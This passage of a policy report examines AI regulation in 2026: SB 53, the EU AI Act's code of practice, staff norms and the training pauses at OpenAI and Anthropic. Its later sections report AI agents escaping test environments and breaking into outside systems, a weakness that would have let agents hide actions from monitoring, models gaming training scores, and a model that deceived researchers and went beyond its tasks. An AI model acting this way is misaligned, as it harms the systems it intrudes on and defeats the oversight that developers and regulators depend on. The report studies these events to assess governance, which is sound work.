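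SB 53 could also lose force without a vote in Congress, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government buys AI from several of the companies the law covers, and a future contract could in principle include terms that a developer's California framework would forbid.

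## The European Union's AI Act: signing a code before fines were possible

The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and AI agents, from 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, could not enforce those duties or fine developers until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the gap as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

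| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate developers of these models, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems apply (postponed from August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products apply (also postponed) |

Under the deterrence rule, a fine of zero gives a purely calculating developer no reason to comply. But developers knew when the year without fines would end, and any that needed six months to set up incident reporting had to start well before August 2026. Their behavior in autumn 2025 is therefore better evidence of other motives than their behavior in July 2026.

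### A voluntary way to obey a compulsory law

The Commission gave developers a standard way to show that they were complying with the act, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few that train the most advanced ones (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The act's safety duties generally start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

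*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the code's safety chapter for staff at AI companies. Signatories must assess and manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. They must at least protect their models from non-state outside attackers and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. An independent external evaluator must test each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with the model before release. SB 53, by contrast, only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

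Signatories have two days to tell the AI Office about serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not count as reportable in California, but a similar break-in would seem to have a five-day deadline under the code, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The act still applies to a developer that refuses to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must explain how their own measures satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Officials also promised to assume good faith from signatories that had not yet carried out every measure. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice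 confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Since a signatory can withdraw at any time, signing carried little risk in the first year.

### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission had asked existing developers to sign before that date, so their signing at about the same time is poor evidence that they copied one another.

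In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. As of January 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

In April, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations later disappeared from the list and one joined, but no large developer left. Some of the small ones may have left because they don't train general-purpose models and so had nothing to gain from lighter supervision of those models.

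Legal calculation can explain most of this pattern, because the act would bind a frontier developer whether or not it signed, and signing made supervision easier. Existing practice probably also made signing less of a burden. The leading developers already had safety frameworks that covered much of the same ground, and xAI signed only the chapter closest to its own framework, out of three. But Meta also had a framework and did not sign, so having one was not enough.

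A peer effect is less evident. Meta's rivals watch it, yet its refusal to sign did not lead the other large American developers to stay out or withdraw later. This is only a weak test, because Meta never joined and so its rivals had no departure to copy.

Bertuzzi reported that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The AI companies stayed in the code, whereas Wall Street banks had left their climate alliance within weeks when American politics turned against it. Leaving the alliance freed a bank from its promises, but a developer that left the code would still have the same legal duties and would probably face more questions from officials.

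### What companies did before August 2026

A company's published safety framework does not reliably show the effect of European law. California's governor signed SB 53 eight weeks after the European duties began, and from then on the largest developers were preparing for both laws. Anthropic also withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026 despite having signed the code, halfway through the year between the duties taking effect and fines becoming possible.

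The act also required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models, and anyone could check whether they had. The Commission later wrote to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts their number at more than 30, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke of about 20 letters on copyright and training data. A fair number of companies had apparently neglected a fairly easy duty before they could be fined for it. Some may have been exempt, because the duties initially covered only models released from August 2025.

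The large developers had more contact with the Commission, but some cooperated more than others. Before enforcement began, IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported that OpenAI was giving the Commission access to a new model amid concern about cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had signed the same code, was under pressure to open its Claude Mythos model to EU institutions. It declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once officials' powers started in August, they would make sure they got access if they needed it.

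The episode fits the legal explanation for compliance, since the Commission could not compel either company and got access only where the company wanted to give it. Other motives may also have played a part. OpenAI had approached the Commission itself, according to The Decoder, so it may have hoped to look better than Anthropic. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for restricting a model that could help hackers.

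OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their most serious incidents before the Commission could fine them. Officials said the companies had told them about the hacks by their agents before the news became public, Euronext reports. This compliance is only weak evidence that they acted out of duty. Enforcement was days or weeks away and both companies were about to face publicity anyway, so they lost almost nothing by telling officials slightly earlier.

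Such reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they are. Even the office has trouble judging this. In November 2026 Virkkunen said that companies did report incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, some of the gaps come from incompetence, in Kagan and Scholz's sense, and a larger fine would help only if it made companies monitor their agents better.

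### The first letters

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first letters to 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mondaq gives 29 August). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about ten letters concerned safety and went to the companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The Commission sent guidance on external evaluation with these letters.

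It is less clear how far the letters bind the companies. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's commentary calls such requests legally binding and says that developers of general-purpose models can face the full fine for ignoring one. But it also describes a simple kind, used for certain AI systems, that a company need not answer, though any answer it gives must be accurate.

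The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, 3% is $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Under the AI Act, the $12.5 million test that a calculating developer would skip under SB 53 would be worth running if the developer saw at least a 0.7% chance of the maximum fine. A first fine would probably be smaller, and at a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 6.4%.

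The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Losing European customers could easily cost the developer more than the fine.

These sums can deter developers only if they believe the Commission will act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Developers may also expect the US government to defend them. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the bloc would face serious consequences.

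### OpenAI, Anthropic and the exemption for research

The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have become the first serious test of these powers. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), which had not independently verified the account, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

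The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not found a violation or fined anyone.

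The outcome of any proceedings would probably depend on whether the act covers what happens during a test. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the hacks. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a different argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

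The official's reading makes practical sense, since an escaped agent can harm people whether or not its developer has started selling it. But under that reading the duty begins only after containment has failed, when it is too late to take the most useful precautions. The Commission's case would be easier if any model involved was already on sale in Europe, because the developer would then owe the act's safety duties for that model anyway.

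If the companies win this argument, legal pressure to comply will be weakest for internal tests, which outsiders can see least. Even if they lose, the Commission will depend heavily on what developers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

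### The deadline that moved

The act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select staff. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. The final amendment instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendment did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

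A calculating firm would have slowed its preparations before the law changed, because from November 2025 the Commission wanted to postpone the deadline, although it was still in force. If the firm needed to spend €500,000 a year on staff to document and monitor its hiring software, a 16-month delay would save it about €670,000. It would probably put off recruiting those staff but keep any record-keeping software it had already bought. A firm that employed the extra staff throughout the delay would probably have some other motive, such as demand from its customers.

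In November 2026 the Commission looked for organisations to test a draft form for assessing a high-risk system's effects on people's rights, more than a year before anyone would have to use it. Volunteers are evidently still preparing for the requirement, though some may mainly want to shorten the form.

The delay could also affect how firms treat the next deadline. Firms that had prepared for August 2026 paid for work that slower competitors could postpone, and both groups now have reason to wonder whether the December 2027 deadline will also be delayed.

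## AI company staff and the training pauses of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing for days or weeks at a time, although no regulator had ordered them to. That summer, more than a thousand people, many of them AI company employees, signed a letter asking for slower development. The pauses are therefore a chance to see whether professional conviction changes what AI companies do, or whether the law, rivals or self-interest better explains their behaviour.

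### How far AI safety work is a profession

In institutional theory, the influence of professional norms on firms depends on shared training. It is stronger if professionals can lose a licence for breaking the profession's standards, and if they care what colleagues at other firms think of them. AI companies employ several hundred people or more to test models for dangers, study how they misbehave and build safeguards. These employees partly meet the theory's conditions, but much less so than the staff of a nuclear plant.

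| | American reactor operators | Safety staff at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Programmes accredited by the industry's own institute | No common qualification |
| Code of conduct | Industry standards for particular jobs | General codes for computing, and each company's own policies |
| Licence | Issued by the federal regulator, which can act against the holder | None |
| Ties beyond the employer | Inspection visits to other companies' plants | Joint papers, open letters, and moves between companies and outside evaluators |

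The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm, but nobody has to join the society to work on AI. A researcher who refuses to approve a model is relying on their personal reputation and on how hard they would be to replace.

Ties beyond the employer are the strongest of the four. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes colleagues and observers who credit two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, with leading an influential paper on keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of trouble. They and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, had also pushed for a shared standard on this across several companies. The three were acting much as members of a profession would, since they wanted their employer's rivals to adopt the same rule.

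AI company staff also have a financial reason not to resign or ask for delays, because their companies give them shares. Suppose a researcher has $3 million of shares that become hers in equal parts over three years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $2 million. If she stays, and a successful launch would raise the company's value by 20%, delaying the launch puts a $400,000 gain on those remaining shares at risk. She may still ask for the delay, but a salaried reactor operator does not have to weigh such a request against a loss on shares.

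The pace of research also puts pressure on staff. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in practice settings called environments and learns from the scores it receives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by that spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. These may have been honest mistakes, since such monitors do raise false alarms, but a desire to keep training runs moving could also explain them.

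### When staff spoke up

OpenAI staff have forced the company to change course once, in a dispute over who should run it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

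No AI company could ignore nine in ten of its employees. But the board had not given a specific safety reason for dismissing Altman, so signing the letter did not mean opposing safety. The dismissal also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many staff may have sincerely believed that the board was destroying the company, but nobody can separate that belief from their financial interest.

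Safety staff had less success on their own. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable future models, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved their team. Vox reported that month that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition within days.

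In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had already dropped the most criticised clause after the press reported it. Later that year it published a policy on raising concerns, but it did not accept the right to go public.

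The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked the American government, rather than the companies, to pace AI development. It had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. Wang, who signed it, later counted 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of the staff of frontier developers, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. That would be a large share for a public letter that criticises the signatories' own industry, but unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they did not threaten to leave.

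Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed the letter, and on 31 August it said it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together "as soon as possible". The letter may have influenced this position. The position also suited Anthropic, which had dropped its own pause commitment in February on the grounds that pausing alone was pointless.

Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interested. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision, and his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. Within about a week, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.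 Such a plan probably took longer than a week to prepare, so the resignation more likely affected the timing of the announcement than the decision to make it.

### Whom staff may warn

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects some of these employees, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong. If they sue, they must show that the report contributed to their punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates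 to the people who use it.

These protections have considerable gaps. The act covers only staff with safety duties, so an engineer who trains models but has no such duties must rely on older California law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so an employee who simply thinks the company is moving too fast is not protected. The act protects warnings made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those made to a journalist or an external evaluator.

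A dispute at OpenAI soon showed why the list of recipients matters. Around the start of October 2026 the company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. KJZZ reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Balesni denied sharing any trade secrets and wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

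*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the three researchers' open letter with an internal memo and a public statement. The company said it agreed with their recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. It also alleged a further breach of trust but, according to Mowshowitz, did not say publicly what the breach was.

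Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If the three gave an evaluator information without permission, SB 53 would probably not protect that disclosure, however good their motives. If OpenAI dismissed them for warning their own managers about a catastrophic risk, the law might protect them. Either way, the researchers say their former colleagues have become more afraid to speak. Korbak had earlier written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so. Employees who remember that post will now be more hesitant to write a similar one.

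### What the companies stopped, and for how long

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of the month Anthropic reported that its models had entered real computer systems three times, after someone mistakenly left an internet connection open in an outside company's test. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

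OpenAI first halted the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, it had found that Astra, a model in development, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and had slowed work on that model as well. The table combines these measures with the later ones.

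| What stopped | When | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July attack | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until late August | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | No restart date announced for these runs |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Resumed by 31 August |
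| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, cancelled in late September | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability but judged its safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026). It also reported that Astra did not try to attack surrounding systems in a test based on the July incident, whereas an older model tried in 56% of runs.

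The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and spent the next 11 days having teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before resuming training.

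METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses that OpenAI's own checks had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

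OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

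### Law and rivals as explanations

Legal action against OpenAI mostly came after the pauses. A California official said on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53. The European Commission sent its first letters on 24 August, after the two-week pause had ended, and California sued in November. When OpenAI delayed Astra in early August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

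But the companies could have acted in anticipation of legal action. Their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which exposed them to lawsuits under ordinary law, and the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry that summer. SB 53 also obliges OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, which required it to slow development of a model like Astra until it had the right safeguards. The law could therefore explain that part of the slowdown, but it explains the rest less well because OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its existing framework.

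The cost also makes SB 53 an unlikely main cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the hack. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. If a company weighing costs took these steps for legal reasons, it must have feared European fines or private lawsuits more than SB 53.

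The two leading developers paused within weeks of each other, but probably not because one copied the other. They disagreed in public about the need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic disclosed its own, narrower pause only on 31 August. That pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by then, so it probably began before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's openness may still have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its pause.

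Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack prompted the investigation that uncovered three incidents of its own. Anthropic also concluded that it should isolate its test environments better. This is closer to how nuclear operators learned from one another's accidents than to imitation for appearances.

Meta's position is also hard to reconcile with a cascade. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that no industry-wide slowdown was needed, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently delay a model without accepting that every company should. But his remark suggests that by then AI companies could mention a delay with pride.

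### Staff judgement and self-interest

The best evidence that professional norms drive compliance predates the July attack. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model after finding that it was learning to game its scores. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The same month its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their previous jobs.

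No scandal or regulator had forced Anthropic to do any of this. However, the account comes from the company, which published it while defending its record. Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to do much of this work anyway, because a model that cheats in training is a worse product and a stolen one helps competitors. Still, the security team could take staff from other projects, which professionals with convictions but no authority could not have done.

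OpenAI has given its staff a similar power. Under the monitoring system it described in August, software that detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this makes stopping the default, so an engineer does not have to persuade a manager to pause. OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used it.

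There is less evidence that staff brought about the pauses. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, told Axios that researchers at the laboratories were seriously concerned because the problem was more widespread than they first thought. He was describing other companies' employees at second hand. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said who proposed the pauses or whether anyone opposed them.

Fear of further harm fits the details better than any other explanation. OpenAI first stopped the work most likely to harm outsiders, which let models run code or use the internet, and then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Work on customer products continued. After the two-week pause, OpenAI resumed some smaller training runs under stricter controls before it restarted the largest one, and held others back for longer. A company worried about another break-in would act this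 way, though a company trying to protect its sales would too.

Commercial motives are just as hard to rule out in OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses were the natural customers for a model designed to work with little help, and few of them would want one that exceeded its instructions. Cancelling it cost OpenAI some sales, but the company was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor within two months. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well forgive a short delay more readily than another hack.

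The July incidents probably frightened the companies' leaders, who had commercial and moral reasons to prevent a repetition. Legal exposure may well have added to their fear. Safety and security staff then seem to have had a large say in what stopped and what had to change before it resumed. None of the pauses lasted long enough to show what the companies would do if safety required giving up a lead over a competitor for six months.

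### The promise to let evaluators in

A peer effect is much easier to see in the companies' next promises. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. The pledge was public, so job candidates and journalists could easily compare the two companies on it.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

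OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) show.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
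|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and may withhold some information |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests during six weeks on site | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
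| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it requires only an independent auditor or evaluator.

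Restrictions on talking to employees matter most for compliance driven by professional norms. If someone who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. At Peach Bottom, the engineers who saw operators sleeping went to the regulator because managers ignored them. An OpenAI employee in a similar position would find it hard to reach an assessor without the company knowing.

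OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also won some useful rights. OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so they can at least see where evidence is missing.

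OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the programme, so no report from these assessments could have influenced that launch. As with safety frameworks, the company copied its rival's promise within hours but accepted far fewer of the terms that would make the promise burdensome.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal records would help most in explaining why the companies paused. California's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's demands for testimony may bring out emails from July and August that show who first proposed stopping and what reasons they gave. If the companies' lawyers drafted the plan after estimating the likely damages, the legal explanation would be much stronger. If safety staff asked for a pause before the Hugging Face attack and managers agreed only afterwards, staff judgement alone was not enough to bring one about.

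OpenAI's future conduct could be even more informative. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. That cost recurs, and outsiders cannot easily see whether the company is still paying it. Legal and commercial pressure will probably ease if a year passes without another public incident. If embedded evaluators then found that OpenAI was still monitoring as thoroughly as before, that would be good evidence that it does so out of conviction, especially if a competitor had gained an advantage by monitoring less.

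Staff turnover offers another test of professional norms. OpenAI has already lost three researchers central to its work on monitoring models' reasoning. If that work shrinks while the law and OpenAI's rivals stay much the same, professional norms had more influence than the pauses alone would suggest, and the company has weakened that influence.
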